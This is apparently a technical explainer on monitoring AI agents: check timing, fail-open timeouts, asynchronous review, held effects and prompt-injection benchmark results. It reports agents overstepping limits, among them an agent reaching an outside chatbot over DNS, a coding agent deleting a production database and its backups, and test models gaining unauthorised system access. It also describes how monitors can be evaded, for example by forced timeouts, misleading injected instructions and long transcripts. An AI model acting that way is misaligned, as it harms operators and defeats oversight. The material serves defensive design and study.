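Anthropic made auto mode the default on its individual and team plans in August 2026 and published new measurements. It had 1,053 paid testers work on a coding task and replaced one approval request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers who had answered more than 50 requests refused it only about 5% of the time. The testers were not working on their own code, so they may have been less careful than real users, but the result suggests that constant approval requests are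 a weak safeguard and that, to be fair, tests of a monitor should compare it with what people actually do.

In a separate test, the safety company Apollo Research inserted attacks into real coding sessions. Anthropic then gave the classifier more information about its surroundings, and the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. The 17% figure comes from different actions, which real agents attempted without an attacker, so neither the 12% nor the 7% replaces it.

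### Codex's Auto-review

Codex relies more on a sandbox, which restricts the files and network connections the agent can use. Auto-review judges only the agent's requests to go beyond the sandbox. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, illustrate how this works inside OpenAI with 10,000 actions. Of these, 9,280 stayed in the sandbox and ran without review. The reviewer approved 713 of the other 720 and denied 7. After four of the denials, the agent found a safer way to continue, and after the other three, it stopped to ask the user.

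Codex can use a slow reviewer because only 7.2% of actions go to review. Even a ten-second review would add an average of 0.72 seconds per action. The drawback is that the reviewer never examines anything that happens inside the sandbox. That is acceptable for a coding agent whose sandbox contains only project files, but it would not be for a shop that let its agent issue refunds from inside the sandbox.

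In April 2026 the reviewer ran on GPT-5.4 Thinking at low reasoning effort. Unlike Claude Code's classifier, it receives tool results. OpenAI says the reviewer can also look up missing information with read-only tools, though it rarely does. A reviewer like this could open the shop's order and check whether anyone had booked a replacement. Each lookup adds time because the model has to read the result and decide what to do next. If every lookup took as long as the 3.75-second agent step, three would add about 11 seconds. Tool results can also carry an attacker's instructions to the reviewer. Testers at OpenAI found ways to mislead it into approving commands, although Trębacz and colleagues don't say whether the testers used tool results.

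Trębacz and colleagues measured recall, the share of dangerous cases that the reviewer caught:

| Test | Recall |
|---|---|
| Synthetic overeager actions | 90.3% |
| Synthetic prompt injections | 99.3% |
| Hard cases from MonitoringBench | 96.1% |

The MonitoringBench figure counts a run as caught if the reviewer would reject any action in it, which is easier than rejecting each harmful action. Recall is 99.3% for attacks that run an attacker's code, steal secrets or upload data. It drops to 90.2% when destructive deletions and data tampering are included, although the researchers often agreed with the reviewer that the extra cases were not serious.

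On ordinary work, the reviewer approved 99.1% of the requests that users had approved themselves. This is weaker evidence of a low false positive rate than it seems, because users approve almost everything. Some of the requests the reviewer denied may have deserved to be denied.

Auto-review missed 9.7% of the overeager actions in OpenAI's synthetic cases, while auto mode missed 17% of those in Anthropic's real cases. Because the cases differ in kind, the two rates don't show which product misses fewer.

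Trajectory Labs, a testing company that Anthropic hired, ran the same 72 prompt-injection scenarios against both products in July 2026, ten times each. With GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, 19.03% of attacks succeeded without a sandbox or reviewer and 5.83% succeeded with Auto-review. None succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. But with no safeguards, an average of only 0.09% of attacks succeeded against recent Claude models, so we can learn almost nothing from the test about what auto mode's classifier adds. OpenAI also released a new version of Auto-review shortly before Anthropic published the results.

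### When the verdict comes late

Every check needs a time limit and a rule for what happens when the limit passes. Copilot Studio, Microsoft's product for building agents, lets a company connect its own monitor, which can approve or block each tool call. According to both Microsoft's announcement of the feature and its developer documentation, the monitor has one second to respond. If it doesn't respond in time, the agent assumes approval and continues.

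This limit rules out much of the table. Llama Guard takes 0.15 seconds, which leaves time for network delays, but Safety Sentry averages 1.57 seconds, so a typical refusal would arrive after the tool had started. A two-stage check would do even worse. With the times assumed above, the first stage approves harmless actions in 0.3 seconds, but every action it flags takes 4.3 seconds, so Copilot Studio would let the flagged actions through.

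A builder can avoid this by giving the monitor its own, shorter limit. If the second stage has not finished after 0.8 seconds, the monitor replies "block" and gives the reason, so slow checks fail closed. The agent will still go ahead if the monitor's server is down or the reply gets lost, because in those cases Copilot Studio receives no answer.

Claude Code's hooks do almost the reverse, since by default a timeout blocks the call but a crash doesn't. Codex reports a timeout separately from a denial and tells the agent that a timeout alone doesn't prove the action is unsafe. The distinction is useful because after a denial, Codex tells the agent not to pursue the same result by another route, which would make little sense if the reviewer had merely been slow.

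Even rare timeouts affect most long runs. If 1% of checks time out independently, the chance that a run with 200 checks has at least one is

1 − 0.99<sup>200</sup> = 87%.

If the system fails open, an average of two actions per run go unchecked. If it fails closed and ends the run, only 13% of such runs finish. Failing closed ends far fewer runs if the software can repeat the check. The chance of two timeouts in a row is 0.01%, so only about 2% of runs would time out twice on the same action. But timeouts often happen together, for instance when a model provider has an outage, and then repeating the check won't help.

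When timeouts are random, there is a reasonable case for failing open. In the earlier example, 20 of 10,000 refund requests were improper, so the expected loss from letting one $400 refund through unchecked is 0.2% of $400, or 80 cents. Refusing the request and sending the customer to a member of staff probably costs more. Refusal can also be dangerous, such as when a slow monitor causes an agent to be blocked from freezing a stolen account.

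The calculation changes if someone can cause the timeout. A dishonest customer could attach a very long document to a refund request so that the monitor runs out of time to check it. The chance that the unchecked refund is improper is then close to 100%, and the expected loss is about $400. Failing closed removes the customer's incentive, but an attacker who only wants to disrupt the shop could still use long documents to block legitimate work. Limiting the length of the monitor's input helps in both cases.

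The builder can also have a simpler check ready for when time runs out. Solko-Breslin and colleagues did this in their tests. If a solver had not finished within 15 seconds, the monitor used a looser upper bound on the risk where one was available. Because the looser bound never understates the risk, the monitor might block more harmless actions but would not let more dangerous ones through. The shop could fall back on a fixed rule that approves refunds under $50 for customers who have had no other refund that year, and sends the rest to a person. The software should discard any verdict that arrives after the fallback has acted.

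A slow reply from the monitor and a crash can have different results in the same product, so the builder should test them separately. In a test account, the builder can delay the monitor's reply past the time limit, then shut the monitor down, and check the payment processor's records each time to see whether the refund went through.

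## Letting the monitor run behind the agent

When a check is too slow for the agent to wait for, the builder can let the agent continue and review its actions afterwards. This is already common inside AI companies. According to *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* (monika_j and Hobbhahn, 2026), AI monitors are now the main oversight of the agents that developers run internally.

An asynchronous monitor can reason for a minute about a single refund without keeping the customer waiting. It can also judge several actions together. Suppose the shop's agent issues 40 refunds of $45 in one afternoon, all to the same card. A synchronous monitor has to judge the first refund before the agent issues the others, and may well approve it. An asynchronous monitor can look at all 40 and flag the first along with the rest.

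A longer record can also make a dangerous action harder to find. Anthropic's alignment risk update of April 2026 reports a test of this on 20 hard cases. The monitor flagged 87% of them when it read them alone, 63% when 200,000 tokens of harmless work came first, and 32% when another 200,000 tokens were also added afterward. The last condition is less like Anthropic's real setup, where the monitor reads a transcript many times as it grows.

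In exchange, the builder gives up preventing anything that commits before the verdict.

### How many actions come before the stop

The exposure is the number of actions an agent completes between a harmful action and the moment someone stops it. If the agent acts at an average rate λ and the delay is *D*, the exposure is

*N* = λ*D*.

An agent that acts every 3.75 seconds, the speed Chen and colleagues measured, takes 16 actions a minute. If it takes 30 minutes to stop, it completes 480 actions first. Those 30 minutes might break down like this:

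| Part of the delay | What happens | Time | Actions completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queueing | The record of the action waits for the monitor | 5 minutes | 80 |
| Review | The model reads the record and reaches a verdict | 30 seconds | 8 |
| Alert | The verdict reaches someone who can stop the agent | 4.5 minutes | 72 |
| Response | That person investigates and stops the agent | 20 minutes | 320 |

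A model that reasons ten times faster would cut the review to 3 seconds, which saves only about 7 of the 480 actions.

A faster model can save much more time in the queue if the monitor is busy. In the simplest queueing model, where one monitor handles randomly arriving reviews of varying length, the average wait before a review starts is

*s*ρ / (1 − ρ),

where *s* is the average review time and ρ is the share of time the monitor is busy. With 3-second reviews and a monitor that is busy 95% of the time, the wait is 57 seconds. A model twice as fast would be busy 47.5% of the time, and the wait would fall to 1.4 seconds.

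If each review takes longer than the gap between actions, the monitor falls further and further behind. Suppose one monitor needs 5 seconds per review and the agent acts every 3.75 seconds. After eight hours, 1,920 actions are still waiting, and the newest will wait 2 hours and 40 minutes. The builder can run several monitors in parallel, review only a sample, or review actions in batches. Batching adds its own delay, because the first action in a batch of 20 waits 71 seconds for the last.

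An ordinary language model also can't take in new events until it finishes reasoning about earlier ones. In *LLMs are General Asynchronous Agents*, Yakushev, Mazur and colleagues (2026) built a framework that runs several streams of the same model with shared memory, so that one stream can take in events while another reasons. They used it for system monitoring and other tasks without training the models for it. The models can also set up such streams themselves, but not yet reliably.

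A faster monitoring model doesn't speed up the alert or the response, which can account for most of the delay. Rein (2026), in *AI systems could cover up misbehavior*, links to an OpenAI report on an agent that used DNS, the internet's address-lookup system, to reach an outside chatbot. OpenAI's monitor flagged the behaviour within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it 3 minutes later. OpenAI stopped the run 2.5 hours after that.

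If that agent had acted every 3.75 seconds, it would have completed up to 240 actions before the flag, 48 more before the review began, and another 2,400 before the stop. An instant monitor would have prevented at most 9% of these actions, while automatically pausing the run when the monitor flagged it would have prevented 91%.

### A database deleted in nine seconds

The exposure formula counts actions, but a single action can do all the damage. In April 2026 Cursor, a coding agent running on Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the production database of PocketOS, a startup that makes software for car rental businesses. According to the OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), the agent had misinterpreted a routine task.

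In Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds*, PocketOS's founder, Jeremy Crane, says that a single call to the company's cloud provider, Railway, deleted both the database and its volume-level backups. PocketOS lost months of data and suffered a 30-hour outage.

At 3.75 seconds per action, an agent can take only two or three actions in nine seconds. Even an asynchronous monitor that reached a verdict in one second would probably have been too late, because the provider had already accepted the call.

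The loss of the backups also shows that a builder can't tell from an action's name whether it can be undone. A deleted database can be restored from a recent copy stored elsewhere, unless the same call also deletes that copy. The builder should count a deletion as reversible only if the agent's credentials can't reach the backup and someone has successfully restored from it.

### When the agent should wait

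An agent should wait for a check if the expected loss that waiting would prevent is greater than the harm the delay would cause. Only irreversible loss should count, because an equally accurate asynchronous monitor would flag the same action later, and someone could then reverse any other damage.

Let *p* be the chance that an action is harmful, *d* the share of harmful actions that the monitor catches, *U* the loss that nobody can undo, and *C* the cost of waiting. The agent should wait if

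*p* *d* *U* > *C*.

*U* includes the time spent on the repair, because that time can't be recovered. *C* includes the losses caused when the check wrongly blocks harmless actions.

Take a coding agent that edits a file under version control while a developer waits for it to finish. Suppose one edit in 1,000 is harmful and the monitor catches 90% of those. Restoring the file takes five minutes of the developer's time, which costs $5 at $60 an hour. Waiting would then prevent an expected loss of

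0.001 × 0.9 × $5 = 0.45 cents.

A four-second check costs 6.7 cents of the developer's time, even if it never blocks a harmless edit. The agent should therefore make the edit and let the monitor review it afterwards.

This assumes that the alarm comes soon. If it comes 30 minutes later, the agent may have taken 480 more actions that build on the bad edit. If the developer then needs two hours to sort them out, at a cost of $120, the expected loss rises to 10.8 cents, and waiting four seconds becomes worthwhile. A late alarm can therefore justify a synchronous check even for actions that are easy to reverse one at a time.

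Now take the $400 refund, which the shop can't take back. As in the earlier example, 0.2% of refund requests are improper and the monitor catches 90% of them. Waiting prevents an expected loss of

0.002 × 0.9 × $400 = 72 cents.

Suppose the shop values the customer's time at one cent a second, so a four-second check costs 4 cents. If the monitor wrongly blocks 1% of proper refunds and each mistake takes $5 of staff time to fix, that adds about 5 cents. The total of 9 cents is far below 72 cents, so the agent should wait. Under these assumptions, waiting stays worthwhile until the check takes about 67 seconds. For a slower check, the shop could hold the refund while the agent works on something else.

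The builder will rarely know *p* accurately, especially for rare disasters. It is often easier to calculate the break-even value of *p* for waiting, *C* / (*dU*). If losing a production database would cost $100,000, a check that costs 6.7 cents is worth waiting for if more than one deletion in 1.35 million is a mistake. Few builders could be confident that their agent makes mistakes less often than that.

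The rule also needs a higher *p* for requests that contain an attacker's text, because an average over all customers is too low for them. A builder who can't tell which requests these are should assume a higher *p* for every request.

Anthropic makes a similar distinction for its own agents. In April, it called asynchronous monitoring "an unsuitable mitigation" for actions it could not recover from. Its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, contains separate arguments about reversible and irreversible threats.

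### How Anthropic reviews its agents afterwards

The April update describes asynchronous monitoring of the agents that Anthropic's staff use. Two monitors ran on Claude Opus 4.6. The first read the agent's output, including its reasoning, and covered all traffic from the most common agent programs for most internal users. The second also read the prompt but covered only a quarter of the actions from those programs, plus everything the first flagged and a small share of other traffic.

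Reading a quarter of the actions covers more than it might seem, because each prompt usually contains the history of the run so far. If the system samples actions independently and the prompt keeps the whole history, the chance that the second monitor reads a given action at least once is

1 − 0.75<sup>*k*+1</sup>,

where *k* is the number of later actions in the run. For an action with nine more after it, the chance is 94%. For the last action in a run, it is only 25%. A builder who samples in this way should therefore always include the last action.

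A second stage filters out common false alarms and summarises the most worrying cases. Researchers read about 50 runs a week. At that pace, they will probably learn of most problems after the run has ended. They can still repair damage and prevent a repeat, but are unlikely to interrupt the agent.

Pausing a run automatically at the first flag would be faster, but it would interrupt much harmless work. The second monitor flagged about 1% of the internal traffic it read. It would read about 50 actions in a harmless run of 200, and if flags were independent, the chance of at least one would be about 40%. Anthropic's second stage discards 95% of this monitor's flags, which would reduce the chance to 2.5%. Flags probably cluster in the same runs, so the true figures may be lower. Still, an automatic pause would be better attached to the second stage than to the first.

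But the second stage can discard flags that matter. Claude Mythos Preview twice mistakenly deleted large numbers of jobs on Anthropic's computing cluster. The monitors flagged both incidents, but neither reached a researcher through this system. Anthropic thinks this was probably because the second stage concentrated on the most serious risks. Builders who also want to catch ordinary accidents should test the second stage on them.

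Outside evidence about the monitoring is limited. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the August report's section on misalignment in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers relied solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report and describe their review as "relatively lightweight". They had less access to information than Anthropic later announced for independent evaluators.

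The April system also covered only a minority of agents' work in sandboxes and left out most evaluations. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company monitored some high-risk evaluations in real time but generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts afterwards. In July, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which models under test had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. The models were running in an outside company's test environment that was mistakenly connected to the internet.

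Anthropic then added a classifier to its internal evaluations that checks for attempts to probe or escape the test environment, and for unexpected internet access. When it detects either, it blocks the action before the tool runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Checking before the tool runs fits the rule for waiting, since nobody can undo a break-in at another company, and a delay of a few seconds does little harm in a test. The company also extended its after-the-fact monitoring to most other internal work by its frontier agents.

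An asynchronous monitor can also stop working without anyone noticing, because the agents carry on as before. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the company's report, Anthropic disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in a safety classifier for chemical and biological risks. To detect such failures, a builder can send the monitor a known bad action every day and alert someone if no flag comes back.

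### Holding only the final reply

*AgentDoG 1.5* (2026), from the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, combines the two approaches. A proxy copies the agent's messages, tool calls and results to the monitor while the agent works, and the tools run without waiting for the monitor. When the agent has drafted its final reply, the system holds the draft while a small language model judges the whole run. The system then delivers the reply or blocks it.

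The paper gives two reasons for checking just before the agent's final reply. First, checks after every tool call would add up to a long delay. Second, agent frameworks offer different hooks for tool calls, but the common frameworks all allow a check just before the final reply.

The researchers tested the monitor on an OpenClaw agent running GLM-5.1. The table shows how many runs still ended in an unsafe reply. The times are estimates based on the paper's figures for time to first token, time per token and answer length.

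| Test | No monitor | Llama Guard 3 8B | AgentDoG 1.5 4B | Time for AgentDoG's full answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ClawSafety | 9 of 16 | 4 of 16 | 3 of 16 | 8.8 s |
| AgentHazard (theft of prompts and other internal information) | 109 of 260 | 109 of 260 | 70 of 260 | 10.5 s |
| CIK-Bench | 33 of 35 | 14 of 35 | 15 of 35 | 7.9 s |

AgentDoG clearly did better on AgentHazard, where Llama Guard made no difference. On the other two tests, the results were nearly the same, and Llama Guard took only about a tenth of a second. The online test results don't include how many harmless replies either monitor blocked, so they can't show which would be better in ordinary use.

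The paper describes AgentDoG's delay as less than a second, but that is the time to the first token. The model writes an analysis of several hundred tokens along with its judgement, so the user waits about eight to ten seconds. That may be acceptable once at the end of a task, but running the check before each of ten tool calls would add about a minute and a half.

These results apply only to harm that blocking the reply can prevent, such as revealing a secret to the user. The researchers kept only 35 cases from CIK-Bench because many of its attacks do their damage through tool calls made before the reply.

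Even some of the remaining cases are doubtful. In ClawSafety's financial cases, a run counts as unsafe if the final reply indicates that the agent has completed a harmful transaction. Blocking the reply improves the score, but if the agent has already sent the money, blocking doesn't recover it and leaves the user unaware of the loss. A builder who uses this design should have a blocked reply trigger an alert that lists the actions the agent has already taken.

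### What an alarm has to set off

An alarm that only sends a message leaves the agent running until someone reads it. The software should therefore take some steps immediately, and the first can be milder than stopping the agent. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* lists six responses besides allowing or denying an action: pause, escalate, narrow, modify, defer and roll back. After a suspicious refund, for example, the shop could narrow the agent's permissions so that it can still answer customers but can't send money. A false alarm would then do the shop little harm, and a person could decide whether to stop the agent completely.

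If the alarm is serious, the software should revoke the agent's credentials first. This also cuts off scripts and child agents that use those credentials, including any that nobody knows about. Revocation is easiest if a separate service holds the payment processor's key, because that service can refuse one agent without interrupting the others.

Revocation doesn't always take effect immediately, because some services accept an access token until it expires without checking whether it has been revoked. Short token lifetimes limit the damage. Anthropic, for instance, requires accounts with privileged access to its cloud systems to sign in again every hour. But at 16 actions a minute, an agent with a one-hour token could still take up to 960 actions before the token expires.

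Next, the software has to stop everything the agent started. If it kills only the agent's main program, `settle.py` may continue sending refunds in the background. Shutting down the whole container or virtual machine stops all the processes inside it. The software also has to cancel scheduled jobs and stop child agents on other machines, so it needs to keep a list of them from the start of the run. Requests already sent may still take effect, so the repair shouldn't begin until their outcomes are known.

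Before anyone deletes the container, the software should save its logs and files. Without them, nobody can tell which changes to reverse. The agent's credentials shouldn't let it alter those logs, for the same reason that they shouldn't give it access to the backups.

To undo a change, the shop needs to know what was there before, so the software should record the old value and the new version number whenever the agent changes something. The shop generally has to undo changes in reverse order, since later changes may depend on earlier ones.

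An undo can also cause a race. Suppose the agent wrongly changes a customer's address at 10:00, a colleague corrects it at 10:10, and the alarm triggers an undo at 10:30. If the software restores the old value, it could overwrite the colleague's correction. It should restore the old address only if the record hasn't changed since the agent's edit, and otherwise ask a person.

Some effects are irreversible, such as an email a customer has read or a refund that has reached a bank account. The shop can still write to the customer or ask for the money back, but the builder should count these losses in *U* when deciding whether the agent should wait.

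Someone should then look for the same problem in other runs, because a fault in a shared prompt or tool will probably affect more than one agent. Anthropic expects to do this search as part of its investigations, and to reverse the effects of any similar actions it finds. As of April, it had not evaluated how well the investigations work.

The builder can try out the whole response on a test account. A scripted agent takes one forbidden action and starts a background script that attempts a small refund every few seconds. The builder records when the monitor picks up the action, when it reaches a verdict, when the alert arrives and when the payment processor accepts the last refund. These times give the four parts of the delay, and the processor's records show how many refunds went out before the stop. The builder should also run the test at night and at weekends, when the person who receives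 the alert may be asleep.

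## Holding an action's effects until the verdict arrives

The builder can often let an agent keep working during a slow check while the software holds back the effects of the agent's actions. The customer then doesn't have to wait for the agent to resume work, and the agent can't send money before the verdict, as it may if its actions take effect immediately. When the shop's agent requests the $400 refund, the software accepts the request but doesn't pass it to the payment processor. Meanwhile, the agent drafts its email to the customer. If the monitor approves the refund a minute later, the software sends it. Otherwise, the software discards the request and no money moves.

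### Output that nobody can take back

The idea comes from research on recovering from crashes. A long computation on several machines can periodically save its state and return to a saved state after a failure, but returning doesn't undo its effects on the outside world. Elnozahy, Alvisi and colleagues, in *A Survey of Rollback-Recovery Protocols in Message-Passing Systems*, give the examples of a printer, which can't unprint a character, and a cash machine, which can't recover the money it has dispensed. The system must therefore make sure, before releasing any output, that it can recover the state that produced that output. Researchers call this the output commit problem.

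Messages between programs inside the system also complicate rollback. If a program rolls back to a point before it sent a message, the receiver has to roll back too, and so does any program the receiver has since contacted. In the worst case, this "domino effect" sends the whole computation back to the start.

In 2008, Nightingale, Peek and colleagues, in *Parallelizing Security Checks on Commodity Hardware*, used the same approach for security checks that were too slow to run in the ordinary way. One of these was taint analysis, which follows untrusted data through a program's memory. Their conventional version made a program run about 18 times slower. Their new system, Speck, moved the checks to other processor cores:

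1. Speck divides the program's run into stretches of 25 to 50 milliseconds and copies the program to another core at the start of each.
2. The copy repeats the stretch with the security check switched on. Speck gives it the same system-call results that the original received, so that both follow the same path.
3. The original runs ahead. The operating system tracks which files and processes it affects, keeps a log for undoing the changes, and holds output to the screen and network in a buffer.
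4. If the check passes, Speck releases the output. If it fails, the operating system ends the program and undoes everything that depended on it.

If the operating system can neither undo an operation nor hold it back, the program has to stop until the checks catch up.

The table shows how much faster each check ran than its conventional version:

| Check | 4 cores | 8 cores |
|---|---|---|
| Searching memory for leaked data | 4 times | 7.5 times |
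| Scanning files for viruses | 3.3 times | 2.8 times |
| Taint analysis | 1.6 times | 2 times |

The eight-core figures leave out the overhead of tracking and undoing changes, because that part of the system didn't run on the eight-core machine. Nightingale and colleagues put this overhead at a few percent or less. Memory searches gained the most because each one is independent of the others, while taint analysis gained less because each check depends on the results of all the earlier ones.

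The same difference affects an agent's monitor. Suppose an agent takes ten steps of 3.75 seconds, and each produces an effect that needs a ten-second check. If the agent waits for each verdict, the task takes 137.5 seconds. If it runs ahead and the checks run in parallel, the last verdict arrives after 47.5 seconds. If it runs ahead but each check needs the previous verdict, the last one arrives after about 104 seconds.

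### What a monitor gains by waiting

Holding also lets a monitor enforce rules that it otherwise couldn't. In *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), Schneider proved that monitors whose only response to a violation is to stop the program can enforce only safety properties, which are rules that some bad thing never happens. Once a run has broken such a rule, nothing later can repair the violation. One example is the rule that a program must not send messages after reading a file.

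Now suppose the shop requires a written reason for every refund by the end of the run. If the agent paid a refund and stopped before writing the reason, the run would break the rule. The monitor can't determine in advance whether the agent will write the reason. A monitor that can only allow an action or stop the run must therefore block the refund, even if the agent was about to write the reason.

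In *Edit Automata*, Ligatti, Bauer and Walker (2003) described a monitor that can also suppress and insert actions. It can hold the refund while the agent continues, then release it together with the reason, or never release it if no reason comes. In *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (2005), the same researchers proved that such monitors can enforce any safety property that a program can evaluate, provided that the property allows doing nothing. They proved that the monitors can also enforce some non-safety properties. They compared the method to a database transaction, which records its intended changes before applying them.

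The method works for rules that an acceptable run satisfies repeatedly as it goes on. The 2005 paper gives a counterexample in which a program must eventually close every resource it opens. If the program always opens the next resource before closing the previous one, it eventually closes each one, but at least one is always open, so the monitor would hold the actions forever. A shop whose agent always has a refund waiting for a reason could have the same problem if it applied its rule to the whole run, so it should apply the rule to each refund separately.

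The proof also assumes that the program doesn't need a real result from a suppressed action. For example, a monitor can't hold back an email and still give the program a real reply to it. Actions whose effects depend on timing are also unsuitable, and the monitor may lack a secret key it needs to perform an action later.

In a later talk, Ligatti and Reddy called arbitrary postponement "normally unrealistic" for this reason. They proposed a model in which the monitor must deal with each action and its result before the program continues. Such a monitor can do less than one that can postpone freely, but Reddy (2009) showed in *Program Monitoring in a Mandatory-results Model* that it can still enforce more than safety properties. Ligatti and Reddy suggested that a model between the two might be useful, but its monitor would need to detect when the program is waiting for a result.

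### A monitor at the edge of a virtual machine

*Kairos* uses the type of operation to decide whether an agent needs a result. The agent's virtual machine has three connections to the outside, and the monitor covers them all: the files in the user's working directory, the network, and the terminal through which the user gives the task. The design gives three guarantees:

1. Every effect that leaves the virtual machine passes through the monitor.
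2. No effect becomes irreversible before the monitor releases it.
3. An effect that the monitor refuses never becomes visible outside.

These guarantees hold even if the agent is trying to evade the monitor. They depend on the virtual machine having no other exit and on the host and monitor working correctly. They also depend on the agent's model provider not helping the attacker, because the monitor logs traffic to the provider but always lets it through. The guarantees don't cover whether the monitor makes the right decisions.

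The monitor can release an effect, refuse it or defer the decision. It starts with a policy file that names the trusted sources, the sensitive data and the destinations that may receive it, and asks three questions:

1. Does a rule forbid the effect? If so, the monitor refuses it.
2. Do the values that steer the effect, such as the recipient or the command, come from a trusted source?
3. May the destination receive the data?

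If the answers to the second and third questions are both yes, the monitor releases the effect. Otherwise it defers to a reviewer, which is a second language model by default but can be a person. The reviewer can't override a refusal by the policy, and if it fails or gives an unreadable answer, the monitor refuses the effect.

How the monitor holds an effect depends on what the effect would change and whether the agent needs a reply:

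| Kind of effect | Example | What happens before the decision |
|---|---|---|
| Staged | Writing or deleting a file | The change goes into a copy that only the agent can see |
| Stalled | A request that changes something elsewhere | The request waits at the network exit, and the agent receives a stand-in reply |
| Blocking | Fetching a web page | The agent waits |

The prototype treats web requests that use the GET method, which normally fetches information, as blocking, and requests that change something as suitable for stalling. This is only a guess about what the agent needs. For example, a refund request changes something, but the agent may need the refund number from the processor's reply.

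After a deferral, later steps may build on a staged file or a stand-in reply, so the monitor groups their effects with the deferred effect. The reviewer has to decide on the group before anything based on a stand-in reply leaves the virtual machine, and no later than the end of the task. The prototype can keep only one group open at a time, so if the agent produces another effect that needs holding, the reviewer has to decide on the first group early.

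### A planted hook, step by step

*Kairos* uses an example to illustrate the benefit of waiting. An agent sets up a code repository for a user, Alice, and an attacker, Eve, controls the setup guide.

1. The agent reads Eve's guide, which tells it to install a pre-commit hook. This is a script that runs whenever someone saves a new version of the code.
2. The agent writes the hook. Many projects use such hooks, but this one comes from an untrusted page, so the monitor defers the decision and stages the file.
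3. The agent continues and saves a version of the code, which runs the hook inside the virtual machine.
4. The hook tries to send Alice's private key to an outside address, and the policy refuses the request.
5. The reviewer receives this evidence and discards the hook.

If the monitor had to decide at step 2, it could refuse the hook, but refusing hooks like this one would break many legitimate setups. If it allowed the hook, the malicious script would stay in Alice's repository even after the monitor blocked the theft.

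But the monitor gets this evidence only if the hook misbehaves during the hold. If Eve's script did nothing for a week, it would probably look harmless when the task ended, and the reviewer might release it.

### What the tests measured

*Kairos* was tested on AgentDojo and two related benchmarks, AgentDyn and AutoDojo. AgentDyn has open-ended tasks in which the agent discovers what to do as it goes. In AutoDojo, an attacker rewrites its planted instructions over six rounds to get past the defence.

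All three benchmarks simulate their tools inside ordinary software, so there was no virtual-machine boundary to monitor. The researchers used an adapter to turn each simulated tool call into an event for the monitor. They also gave the policy information about which tools were reversible and which argument named the destination, which a monitor at a real boundary wouldn't receive in that form. The security results therefore measure how well the monitor makes decisions, not whether it can catch every effect.

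| Benchmark and agent model | Successful attacks, no defence | Successful attacks, *Kairos* | Ordinary tasks completed, no defence | Ordinary tasks completed, *Kairos* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, GPT-4.1 | 47.0% | 2.7% | 82.7% | 85.1% |
| AgentDyn, GPT-4o | 37.8% | 1.7% | 53.3% | 51.7% |
| AutoDojo, GPT-4o mini | 52.4% | 8.8% | 66.7% | 65.3% |

Successful attacks fell sharply on all three. The differences on ordinary tasks, such as one task out of 60 on AgentDyn, are too small to mean much because each setup ran only once.

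With other defences on AgentDojo, either the agent completed fewer ordinary tasks or more attacks succeeded. CaMeL, which fixes the agent's program in advance, cut successful attacks to 0.2%, but the agent completed only 38.0% of ordinary tasks. With Progent, which has a language model write rules for the agent's tool calls, the agent completed 78.2% of ordinary tasks, but 11.5% of attacks succeeded.

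The 8.8% on AutoDojo probably understates how often a determined attacker would succeed, because the simulated attacker learned only whether each attempt had worked. The attacks that still succeeded involved tasks where the user had told the agent to follow a document, and the reviewer treated the attacker's instructions in that document as the user's own. A shop that tells its agent to "do whatever the customer's letter asks" would create the same weakness.

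The researchers also tried a strict version that refused every effect it would otherwise have deferred. Attacks succeeded about as often as they did with deferral, but the agent completed only 42.7% of ordinary tasks on AgentDojo. This suggests that the policy provides most of the security, and that holding effects for a reviewer lets the agent complete more legitimate work.

The comparison doesn't separate the benefit of holding effects from the benefit of having a reviewer, so a reviewer that decided immediately might have done just as well. None of the benchmarks includes attacks whose steps each look legitimate, so the results don't cover cases like the planted hook, where waiting for more evidence should help most.

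The overhead was small. In separate timing tests, the monitor added about 1.9 milliseconds to each file operation and 1.15 milliseconds to each network request. In ordinary AgentDojo runs, the policy released 83% of effects without consulting the reviewer. The reviewer increased token use by 17.7% in those runs and by 33.6% in runs under attack.

### Where holding goes wrong

Holding works less well when later steps depend on the held effect. On AgentDyn, the share of tasks completed under attack fell from 55.5% without a defence to 37.1% with *Kairos*. Tasks kept 90% of their usefulness when they continued past one held effect, but only 62% when they continued past two or more.

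The shop could run into this when its agent orders a replacement coffee machine. The software holds the order and gives the agent a stand-in reply. The agent then looks up the delivery date, finds no replacement in the database, and orders another. Staged files don't have this problem because the agent reads its own changed copy. The shop can do something similar for its own tools by having the order lookup include pending changes, marked as pending, but it can't do this inside the payment processor's systems.

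A long task may also need many reviews of the same value. When the reviewer allows a message to an address found in a customer's email, it approves that message but doesn't mark the address as trusted, so the next message to that address needs another decision. The researchers suggest letting one approval cover related messages to the same destination. This would save time, but each approval would cover more than the reviewer had examined.

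The monitor can discard a refused effect, but it can't remove the stand-in reply from the agent's conversation history. *Kairos* sends the agent a refusal notice with a list of the withheld effects and an instruction to continue with the rest of the task, but the agent may misunderstand or ignore it. The monitor doesn't hold the agent's replies to its user, so the agent can still tell the user something false. The shop can reduce this risk by wording the stand-in reply as "awaiting approval" instead of "refund complete".

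The real order can also change during the hold. An order that changes once an hour on average has an 8% chance of changing during a five-minute hold. The release therefore needs the same conditional write as any other refund, checked against the version that the agent read. Staged files need the same protection, because copying them back could overwrite a colleague's edits. *Atomix* (2026), a transaction system for agents' tools, gives a similar example of several agents sharing a travel booking. Locking the booking for each call doesn't help, because an agent reads it in one call and changes it in another, and a different agent can change it in between.

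A crash during the hold can leave the software unsure whether it has sent the refund. *Cordon* (2026), another transaction system, keeps a lasting record of which effects it has committed, abandoned, left pending or compensated for. It also attaches idempotency keys to outside requests. Before it commits anything, it requires that:

- the agent's work satisfies the user's current intent, the agent's authority and the policy
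- the outside effects are still on hold
- it can restore the local files and data if something goes wrong.

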